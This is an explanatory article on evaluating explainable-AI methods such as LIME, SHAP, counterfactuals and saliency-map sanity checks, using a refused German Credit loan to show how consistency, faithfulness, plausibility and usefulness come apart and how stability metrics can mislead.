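# Explanation Consistency and Human Review as Evidence of AI Transparency

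## What is an AI explanation, and what would count as evidence that it makes a system transparent?

An AI explanation is information that an organisation gives with a model's output to convey why the model produced it. The model may be a credit-scoring program, a classifier of medical images or a chatbot, and the explanation may be a list of numbers, a coloured image or a paragraph of prose. Research on methods for producing these explanations is called explainable AI (XAI). It grew because many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output.

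Organisations that attach explanations to their systems often call those systems transparent. As evidence, they tend to offer tests showing that small changes to the input barely change the explanations, or reviews in which people find the explanations clear. Whether that is enough depends on what "transparent" means, and it can mean many different things even in the case of a single refused loan.

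### One refusal, explained four ways

German Credit is a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on 800 of them to predict bad credit risk, and treated a predicted risk above 25% as a refusal. The model predicted a 70% risk for one applicant, who wanted to repay over 48 months and had between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks in a checking account. No bank acted on this prediction, but suppose one did and now owes the applicant a reason.

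The bank could send a feature attribution, which gives each input, here each item in the application, a number for its contribution to the output. For this applicant, the checking account and the length of the loan raised the predicted risk, and the credit history lowered it. Two methods of calculating these numbers are the most common.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula with only a few features to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

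*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method that starts from the model's average output, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. The size of each move depends on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between the average output and this applicant's 70%.

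With a linear model and independent features, the SHAP value is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each month of the loan added half a percentage point of risk and the average loan ran for 21 months. A 48-month request would then get 0.005 × (48 − 21) = 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points. The same request would get about 15 points if compared only with approved applicants, whose loans averaged about 18 months, and both figures would be correct for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions of this kind. They also warn against reading an attribution as the real-world effect of changing the feature.

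A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and is told that the bank would have granted it on £45,000. The German applicant might be told that a 12-month loan and a higher account balance would have brought the risk under 25% (these figures are invented). Several such statements can be true of the same refusal, and none of them shows how the model works internally.

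The bank could also show similar past cases. In the loan scenario of *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a loan officer checks a recommendation by looking at comparable applicants who got the same result, while the customer wants reasons drawn from their own profile. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an IBM demonstration that also shows whether the similar customers repaid. This matters because repayment is a fact about borrowers, while the other kinds of explanation contain only facts about the model.

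Finally, a language model can write out the reasons. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the application, the predicted risk and the three largest SHAP values. The resulting letter told the applicant that 48 months was "dramatically longer" than the average for approved loans, that the checking account came second, and that the credit history had helped. Here the language model only puts the SHAP values into words, and anyone can check the letter against them. Without those values, its explanation is a guess. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) reports generally low agreement between language models' own rankings of the features and the rankings from SHAP or logistic regression. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that when a language model explains its own answer, the same process generates both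 the answer and the explanation, with no access to information about how the prediction came about.

### Facts about the system and reasons for one output

A bank can disclose a good deal about the credit model without explaining any refusal. For example, it can disclose that the training data are half a century old and that the designers left out sex, age and foreign-worker status. It can also disclose that the model refused 134 of the 200 applicants in the test set at the 25% threshold, because the researchers chose thresholds that would give them enough refusals to study. A list of SHAP values for one applicant includes none of these facts.

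Disclosure helps some applicants more than explanation does. Someone refused a loan at a predicted risk of 30% can make a better argument if they know the threshold than if they know that the loan term contributed most to the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the same point about disclosing a model's uncertainty in a particular case, which can help get a decision overturned even though it is hardly an explanation. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues drew a related distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it.

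### Four properties that come apart

The vocabulary for judging explanations is unsettled. In a talk recorded in Stumpf, Teso and Daly's *Explainability in Focus*, Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications. Four properties cover most of these, and *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same four for medical devices. An explanation of the refused loan can have any one of the four without the others.

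**Consistency**, also called stability or robustness, is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as a loan request going from 5,000 to 5,001 marks. (Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for a different rule, that the number assigned to a feature must not fall when a change to the model leaves the feature's contribution the same or larger.) A bank could reach perfect consistency by sending every refused applicant the same letter blaming the lack of a registered telephone, even though that explanation would be untrue, implausible and useless to the applicants.

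**Faithfulness**, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. A printout of every branch the application followed through every tree in the forest would be entirely faithful. It need not be consistent, because increasing the loan by one mark could send the application down different branches in some of the trees. Many of the branches would also look arbitrary to a loan officer, who could not use the printout.

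**Plausibility** is how well an explanation agrees with what a person would expect or accept. Three entries in the German data sound bad for an applicant but lowered the predicted risk: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". Van den Bulck and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, never described these entries correctly. It typically presented a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal, a mistake the researchers call a "plausible falsehood". A loan officer who learned that a critical credit history *lowers* the risk score would want to know what was wrong with the model or the data, but the smoother, false version gives the officer no reason to ask. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that fluency makes an ungrounded credit rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

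**Usefulness** is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. In the loan example, the officer would see sensible-looking items beside good decisions and gibberish beside bad ones. Officers who overruled the decisions marked with gibberish would do better at their job, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of this effect, so better decisions don't prove that the explanations are faithful.

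The reverse failure, in which an accurate explanation leaves out something the applicant needs to know, is easier to overlook. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method, closely related to SHAP, for choosing the reasons in a credit refusal letter. It compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference profile, divides the difference among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a letter that lists two reasons names the missed payments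 and the inquiries. If the credit-use entry were a clerical error, correcting it would remove all 4 points, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it, even though it reports the division of the score accurately.

### Four claims, each with its own evidence

"Our explanations make the system transparent" can mean any of the following claims. Proof of one is not proof of the next.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A test on the refused loan |
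|---|---|---|
| The explanation is stable | Repeated runs, and small changes that should not matter | Ask for one mark more and compare the reasons |
| It describes the model | Experiments on the model, without human opinion | Alter the items named as decisive and see whether the predicted risk moves |
| People understand it | Tests of what readers can do after seeing it | Ask readers what the model would predict for a 24-month loan |
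| People can tell from it whether the decision is valid | Decisions already known to be right or wrong, and a count of the wrong ones people reject | Give loan officers old files with known repayment records, mistakes included |

Organisations often treat a reviewer's approval as evidence for the second claim. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it cannot be, because people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Reviewers can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. Their approval does not settle the third claim either. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish perceived understanding, which a questionnaire measures, from actual understanding, which requires a test.

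Unlike the others, the fourth claim concerns the decision as well as the explanation. A decision is valid if it is correct by the standard that applies to it. For a refused loan, that might mean that the applicant would have defaulted, that the bank had the right data, or that it used only lawful factors. Why the model produced its output is a separate question. Wachter and colleagues build their counterfactuals on statements of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p", which they note describe only S's belief, and that belief need not reflect reality. Their example is someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign accurately explains the belief but does not support it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), following earlier work, makes a similar distinction for institutions between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and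 a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable.

Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, in the seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues, defines an explanation differently, as a well-founded argument that a conclusion is valid, and accepts that it may not reflect what the model did. Under that definition, the fourth claim matters most and the second no longer applies. An organisation that adopts this definition should say so, since an applicant who reads "the reason for our decision" will assume the explanation describes how the decision was made.

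A faithful explanation does sometimes expose a bad decision. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have no connection with either subject, so anyone can see that they are bad reasons. A long loan and a nearly empty account, by contrast, are plausible reasons to refuse credit, and they would look the same in a letter to an applicant who would have repaid in full. Whether readers can spot an error depends largely on what they already know. For example, an applicant who had asked for a 24-month loan would notice the mistake if the letter listed 48 months.

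Stumpf and colleagues point out that nobody finds out whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. A test of the fourth claim therefore has to use people who got loans, or a standard other than repayment.

### Who offers the evidence, and to whom

Developers run many of these tests to find faults in a model before release. Auditors, who may be accredited bodies such as Germany's TÜV, regulators or interested individuals, then use the results to answer different questions. Stumpf and colleagues say that auditors need explanations that are faithful, stable and cover as many cases as possible, as well as an actual understanding of the system. They consider people's performance with the system, and their reliance on it, irrelevant to an audit. A thorough audit that followed these criteria might therefore never test whether anyone can spot a wrong refusal.

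Regulators can set more specific requirements. A US lender that refuses credit must send a notice of the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as a requirement of faithfulness. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance applying the duty to complex algorithms, but a new rule in 2026 left the duty itself in place.

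In court, the second claim can carry legal weight. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

The people affected have the most at stake in the fourth claim. European law gives some of them a right to an explanation, but they depend on the decision maker to provide it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that someone could use against them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that an organisation can choose the content and presentation of an explanation so that fewer people object.

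## How is the consistency of an explanation tested?

To test whether an explanation is consistent, a developer generates it, changes something that should not matter, generates it again, and measures how much the two versions differ. The developer can change the random numbers used by the explanation method, a detail of the input, the method itself, or the model. A bank could run all four tests on the refused loan, but it could infer little about the other three results from a good result on one.

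### Running the same method again

LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, so they can give different attributions for the same applicant and the same model. LIME draws a new set of altered applications each time. SHAP estimates what the model would predict without, say, the applicant's savings. The model requires a value in every field, so SHAP fills in savings figures from a sample of other applicants, and a different sample leads to different attributions.

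The usual test is to run the method several times and average the similarity over all pairs of runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, uses this formula for $R$ runs on an input $x$:

$$\bar{\rho}(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i<j}\rho_s(\phi_i,\phi_j),\qquad P=\binom{R}{2}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the list of scores from run $i$, $P$ is the number of pairs of runs, and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs rank the features in the same order and −1 when they rank them in reverse order. Five runs, which give ten pairs, are often enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) used a different stability metric and found that the number of runs made little difference for LIME, SHAP and DiCE (a method that generates counterfactuals), although five runs distorted the values somewhat on one dataset.

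Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP with five different samples of 100 background records. For one applicant in the German Credit data, whom the model rated a bad risk with high confidence, the first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. The application, model and prediction were the same in both runs, but an applicant might respond to the first list by asking for a smaller loan and to the second by building up savings.

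This example is more extreme than most. To decide how much disagreement was notable, the researchers generated artificial rankings with a controlled amount of randomness and used the distances between them as a reference level. With the least stable model, a neural network for tabular data, the top-three lists from two runs differed by more than this level in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, though the top feature usually stayed the same. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset, the lists differed by more than this level in 49% of comparisons, and the top feature changed in 43%.

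Hwang and colleagues also compared the same runs by the distance between the two lists of numbers, and by that measure practically none exceeded the reference level. The two results are compatible because several features often have nearly equal attributions. If three features score 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31 in one run and 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31 in the next, the numbers barely change, but the main reason for the refusal does. A bank whose letters list the top reasons should compare rankings, because if it reported only the distance, it could truthfully call its explanations stable while sending out different reasons.

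A bank can also pass this test without making its explanations less arbitrary. If it fixes the random seed, every rerun will use the same sample and produce the same letter, even though another seed would have produced a different one. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the random sample with a summary of typical applicants also made reruns much more alike. But for decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top-three lists from these summaries differed notably from those calculated with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

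### Changing the input slightly

If an applicant asks for one mark more, the reasons for the refusal should stay much the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this expectation into a number, the local Lipschitz estimate. It is the largest change in the explanation divided by the change in the input that caused it:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_2}$$

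In this formula, $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, and $r$ is the radius within which another input $x'$ counts as a neighbour. Nobody can check every neighbour, so the researchers set $r$ to 0.1 and used a search algorithm to look for the neighbour that gives the largest value. For LIME and SHAP, which are slow, they allowed 40 tries per input. The search can miss that neighbour, so the true maximum may be higher than the estimate.

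Explanations changed greatly in tests where the model's output hardly changed. In one test on a photograph of a dog, the model's probability for the correct breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. A person could barely see the difference between the two versions of the photograph, but their heatmaps looked very different.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a simpler metric called maximum sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

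$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

Average sensitivity is the mean of the same distances over a set of sampled neighbours. If the radius $r$ and the measure of distance are the same, maximum sensitivity is at most $r$ times the largest Lipschitz ratio.

Suppose a model has three inputs with attributions of (0.40, −0.60, 0.10), which become (0.30, −0.50, 0.20) when one input, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 0.02. Each attribution has changed by 0.10, so the distance between the two explanations is $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.10^2+0.10^2}\approx 0.173$. Dividing by 0.02 gives a ratio of about 8.7. The local Lipschitz estimate is therefore at least 8.7 and the maximum sensitivity at least 0.173, since another small change might have a larger effect.

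### Why the number means nothing by itself

A reader can't judge whether 8.7 is a good or bad result without knowing how the developer measures distance and in what units. Adding up the three changes, instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, and counting only the largest change gives 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. If the input is the length of a loan and 0.02 on the scale stands for one month, the ratio is 0.17 when the developer measures loans in months and 2.1 in years. Both explanations still put the inputs in the same order with the same signs, so a letter that listed the reasons in order would be identical.

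The size of the change to the input can matter even more. Models built from decision trees contain cut-offs, and an explanation can jump when an input crosses one. If the change of 0.173 above were such a jump, two inputs 0.02 apart on either side of the cut-off would give a ratio of 8.7, while two inputs 0.001 apart would give 173. The ratio has no upper limit as the inputs get closer. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because it cannot grow without limit in this way, and because random sampling gives a workable estimate of it. But maximum sensitivity depends on whether the radius reaches the cut-off. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also notes that limiting maximum sensitivity doesn't rule out sudden jumps, whereas limiting the Lipschitz ratio forces explanations to become similar as the inputs do.

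The tester then has to decide how much change is too much. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no single value of their estimate is ideal, and they use it only to compare methods with each other. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, needed a threshold to train a system that withholds predictions it cannot explain well, so they labelled the least stable 10% of explanations as low quality. This is a reasonable way to find the worst explanations in a batch, but it does not show whether the batch as a whole is good, because 10% will fail however stable or erratic the explanations are.

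Published scores show how hard these metrics are to interpret. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP (the most widely used general-purpose version of SHAP) and a third method on 32 datasets, with 20 slightly altered copies of each input. For models in one high-accuracy group, average sensitivity was 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for Kernel SHAP. Lower sensitivity means more stable explanations, but these scores may overstate LIME's advantage. Each Kernel SHAP explanation used only 200 samples, so part of its score may be random variation that would have appeared without any change to the input. In the same group, LIME's mean *maximum* sensitivity was 0.172, lower than its mean average sensitivity. That is impossible if both metrics use the same altered copies and the same scale,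 so they must have been calculated differently.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested two metrics, average and maximum sensitivity, on explanations whose stability they believed they knew. Both metrics gave perfect scores to explanations taken directly from a decision tree's branches. When the researchers replaced the explanations and predictions with random noise, neither metric identified the noise as unstable, so they concluded that the metrics were unreliable. The noise test is harder to dismiss than the decision-tree test, because even a tree's true explanation changes when an input crosses a cut-off. Sensitivity has no upper limit, so no particular score indicates randomness, and a developer who wants to recognise noise has to measure some noise for comparison.

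### Heatmaps of synthetic mammograms

For images, changes that should not matter include noise, a small movement of the patient or a different X-ray dose. Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put consistency first in their framework for medical devices. A method would have to pass a consistency test, and then tests of plausibility and faithfulness, before doctors spent time judging whether its explanations were useful.

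Their demonstration used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were simulated, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained a detector on lesions with a 7 mm radius and tested it on lesions with a 5 mm radius so that it would make some mistakes. They then produced heatmaps with two methods. Eigen CAM finds the dominant pattern in the network's internal responses to the image, and Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how much the output changes.

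The researchers varied the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images, then used three metrics to compare the heatmaps before and after. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels. The structural similarity index compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Intersection over union divides the area that both heatmaps highlight by the area that at least one highlights, so researchers must decide how bright a pixel has to be to count as highlighted. All three metrics fluctuated notably as the dose and rotation changed, while the detector's accuracy stayed stable.

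Lago and colleagues take this as evidence that heatmaps can behave inconsistently under subtle changes. The changes in dose support that reading better than the rotations do. One example rotates the image by 50 degrees, far more than a patient's slight movement would, and a network may well process an image differently at that angle even if it still finds the lesion. Accuracy is also measured across the whole set of images, so it could stay stable while the detector became more confident about some images and less confident about others. In that case, the heatmaps should change too. To settle the question, one would have to compare each heatmap's change with the change in the detector's output for the same image.

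The framework sets no threshold for any of its criteria, including consistency, which it tests first. Lago and colleagues say that each application needs its own threshold, with a justification. This is sensible, but a manufacturer that reports passing the consistency test has chosen the rotation, the metric and the threshold itself, and the claim is hard to assess unless it discloses all three.

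### Comparing different methods

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same output and are reassured when the methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 of them said they had often found that methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of them said the raw numbers were not comparable, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions measure different things. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

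The researchers built metrics from these habits. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the sets of the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, in explanations $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{Feature agreement}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}$$

$$\text{Rank agreement}=\frac{|\{s\in T_A\cap T_B:\ \text{rank}_A(s)=\text{rank}_B(s)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{Sign agreement}=\frac{|\{s\in T_A\cap T_B:\ \text{sign}_A(s)=\text{sign}_B(s)\}|}{k}$$

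Suppose that, for the refused applicant, SHAP ranks loan length first (raising the risk), the checking account second (raising it) and credit history third (lowering it). LIME ranks loan length first, credit history second and the checking account third, with all three raising the risk. The two lists contain the same features, so feature agreement, also called top-$k$ agreement, is 100%. Only loan length has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 33%. The signs match for loan length and the checking account, so sign agreement is 67%. The bank could quote any of these figures, but if it quoted only the 100%, readers would not learn that the two methods disagree about whether the applicant's credit history raised or lowered the risk.

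The choice of $k$ can also guarantee a fairly high score. COMPAS, one of the datasets in the study, has seven features that describe criminal defendants, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 60% even if one list were random.

The study covered six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave opposing feature rankings (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features, and stronger still for a classifier of news articles, where rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 10% for most pairs. For images, agreement depended on what the methods scored. LIME and Kernel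 SHAP, which score whole regions of a photograph, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

The cause of the disagreement is not specific to the models in this study, which are now old. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to the mathematical choices behind each method, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent". Suppose a model uses income and ignores savings, and applicants with high incomes usually have large savings. One version of SHAP replaces a missing income with figures from random applicants and gives savings no credit. Another version estimates the missing income from the applicant's other details, including savings, so savings gets some credit even though the model ignores it. Both calculations can be correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which explanation is right usually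 amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

Disagreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faulty. Agreement is weak evidence that they are right if the methods share assumptions or if developers have aimed for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for example, proposes making agreement between explanations a training objective for the model. Few people seem to have a principled way to choose between methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

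### Comparing equally accurate models

A bank that trains one credit model could usually have trained many others that predict repayment about equally well, and the reasons it gives an applicant may depend on which one it deploys. Hwang and colleagues tested a mild form of this dependence by retraining models with different random seeds. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on small datasets such as German Credit, and less on the larger datasets.

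Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested more varied models. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine quality. They had no correct explanations to compare against, so they defined five relations that should hold between an explanation and a model's behaviour, changed the inputs, and counted the violations.

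| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
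| Changing features with almost no attribution has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

*Share of cases that violated each relation.*

Only the second and third rows compare models with each other. The high rates in the third row apply to few cases, because two models with SHAP explanations had different top features only 10% of the time for houses and 12% for wine. When the top features did differ, the models' behaviour usually did not reflect the difference. Spieker and colleagues suggest that these differences often come from the explanation method and do not show that the models work differently. If that is right, an applicant who got a different main reason from an equally accurate model would often learn nothing about how the two models differ.

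LIME looks more consistent here because it named the same top feature for nearly every wine model. The researchers leave open whether one feature dominates in all of them or LIME hides real differences between them. They also caution that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method has failed. In the fourth row, for instance, every feature may matter to the model, so even the lowest-ranked one would have some effect. The models are also less diverse than one might expect from the original 85. All 16 house-price models belong to the same family, so the test may understate how much explanations vary across equally accurate models.

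### What a failed test can mean

When an explanation changes more than expected, the first thing to check is whether the method is noisy. A developer can rerun the explanation on the unchanged input and see how much it varies. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) calls this variation the seed-noise floor. The study examines how SHAP and LIME explanations change when developers sort numerical features into bands, for example by replacing exact ages with age groups, and it uses the floor to separate real effects from chance. If two runs on the original input in the worked example already differed by 0.17, the ratio of 8.7 would not show that the change of 0.02 had affected the explanation. More samples would reduce this noise but take more computing time. One of Hwang and colleagues' configurations was run five times, and each run took about 24 hours on a high-end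 graphics processor.

The model itself may also be unstable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and a variant of LIME. It proves that their Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply explanations can change between neighbouring inputs, is at most the model's steepest slope divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the copies. Explanations of a steeper model can therefore change more. A developer can lower this limit by training a smoother model. Raising $\sigma$ also lowers it, but only by averaging the explanation over a wider area, which leaves the model as erratic as before.

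SHAP attributions can help show why an explanation changed, because their sum rises and falls with the model's output. In the worked example, the first set adds up to −0.10 and the second to 0. If these were exact SHAP values with the same baseline, the model's output must have risen by 0.10 when the input moved by 0.02. In a credit model, that would raise the predicted risk by ten percentage points, enough to turn an approval into a refusal. The explanation would have changed because the prediction did, and the bank ought to investigate the model.

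Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation of an unstable model should be stable depends on its purpose. Someone debugging an image classifier needs to see that it reacts to background noise, even if the noise makes the heatmaps erratic. But a person who wants to understand the objects in the image needs to know which features the model uses consistently, and might reasonably want an explanation steadier than the model.

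Finally, the input may lie near a real boundary. Suppose a bank's model has learned to treat loans of more than 48 months as much riskier. An applicant who asks for 49 months should get a different explanation from one who asks for 48, although the requests are almost the same. Developers cannot assume that every failure is a borderline case, since Hwang and colleagues found unstable explanations even for high-confidence predictions. They can check for a boundary by changing the input in small steps and recording the output. If the predicted risk jumps at 49 months, the failed test has revealed a rule that the applicant would want to know about and that a smoother explanation would have hidden.

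## Does a consistent explanation describe what the model did?

Consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be right about the model, as two small examples prove.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose an explanation method always gives each of a model's two inputs an attribution of 0.5, regardless of their values or the model. Because its explanations never change, its local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity are both zero, the best possible scores. It gets these scores for a model that averages the two inputs, where the attributions happen to be correct, and also for a model that ignores the second input. The metrics cannot distinguish the two cases because they compare explanations only with other explanations.

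Now take a model that outputs the larger of its two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. At (0.51, 0.50) the output is 0.51. A slight change to the first input moves the output by the same amount, and a slight change to the second does nothing. The gradient at that point is (1, 0), which describes this behaviour exactly. At (0.50, 0.51) the output is still 0.51, but now only the second input matters, and the gradient is (0, 1). The change in the explanation divided by the change in the input is:

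$$\frac{\|(1,0)-(0,1)\|_2}{\|(0.51,0.50)-(0.50,0.51)\|_2}=\frac{\sqrt{2}}{0.01\sqrt{2}}=100$$

A developer who used this ratio to choose between the two methods would pick the constant answer over the gradient, even though the gradient is right at both points and the constant answer is wrong at both.

SHAP, with (0, 0) as the baseline, gives a different answer: it attributes 0.26 to the first input and 0.25 to the second at (0.51, 0.50), and the reverse at (0.50, 0.51). Its ratio is therefore only 1. These numbers are also correct. They divide the output between two inputs that both started at zero, either of which alone would have raised the output to at least 0.50, whereas the gradient describes how a slight change to the current inputs would affect the output. A test of faithfulness therefore has to specify which of these facts about the model the explanation should match.

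### Randomising the model

The constant method fails because its answer has nothing to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test for this problem in heatmaps. They produced a heatmap from a trained neural network, replaced the network's weights (the numbers it had learned in training) with random ones, and produced a second heatmap. If the two look alike, the heatmap can't depend much on anything the network learned. They randomised the weights cumulatively, starting from the output layer and adding one layer at a time, and also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained.

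A second version of the test used a new network trained on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels of its training images but can only guess the labels of new ones. A heatmap that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels does not explain how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, which produces sharper pictures, but those pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that has no access to any model. An edge detector gives the same result on every run, so it would pass a repeated-run test of consistency.

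Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its attributions still showed the outline of a bird, but their signs were scrambled and their rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero. Someone looking at a heatmap of only the strength of each attribution could have missed the change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute how much failing the randomisation test proves. They point out that a picture of a single handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, so even a faithful heatmap could look the same before and after randomisation. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each image showed an object from one group, such as an espresso, beside an object from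 another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Heatmaps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those from an untrained network highlighted both objects. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how such checks are scored. The structural similarity index is close to zero for two unrelated patches of noise, so a method that returned random dots would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks look somewhat like noise, which may partly explain why they do well. They also show that randomising only the layers nearest the output should leave a faithful heatmap partly unchanged.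 If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank in the heatmap.

These objections apply most strongly to using the scores to rank methods and to tests that randomise only part of a network. The lower-layer argument does not explain why a heatmap would stay the same when all the weights are random, though Yona and Greenfeld's point about images with one object still applies. Passing the weight test proves little in any case. A method could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and return the same random list for every applicant. It would pass the weight test and every consistency test that reruns it or changes the application.

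A random forest has no weights of this kind, but a bank could still use the second version of the test. It could shuffle the repayment records, retrain the model and check whether the reasons in its refusal letters change. If the reasons stayed the same, they could not be describing what the model had learned about repayment.

### Deleting and restoring features

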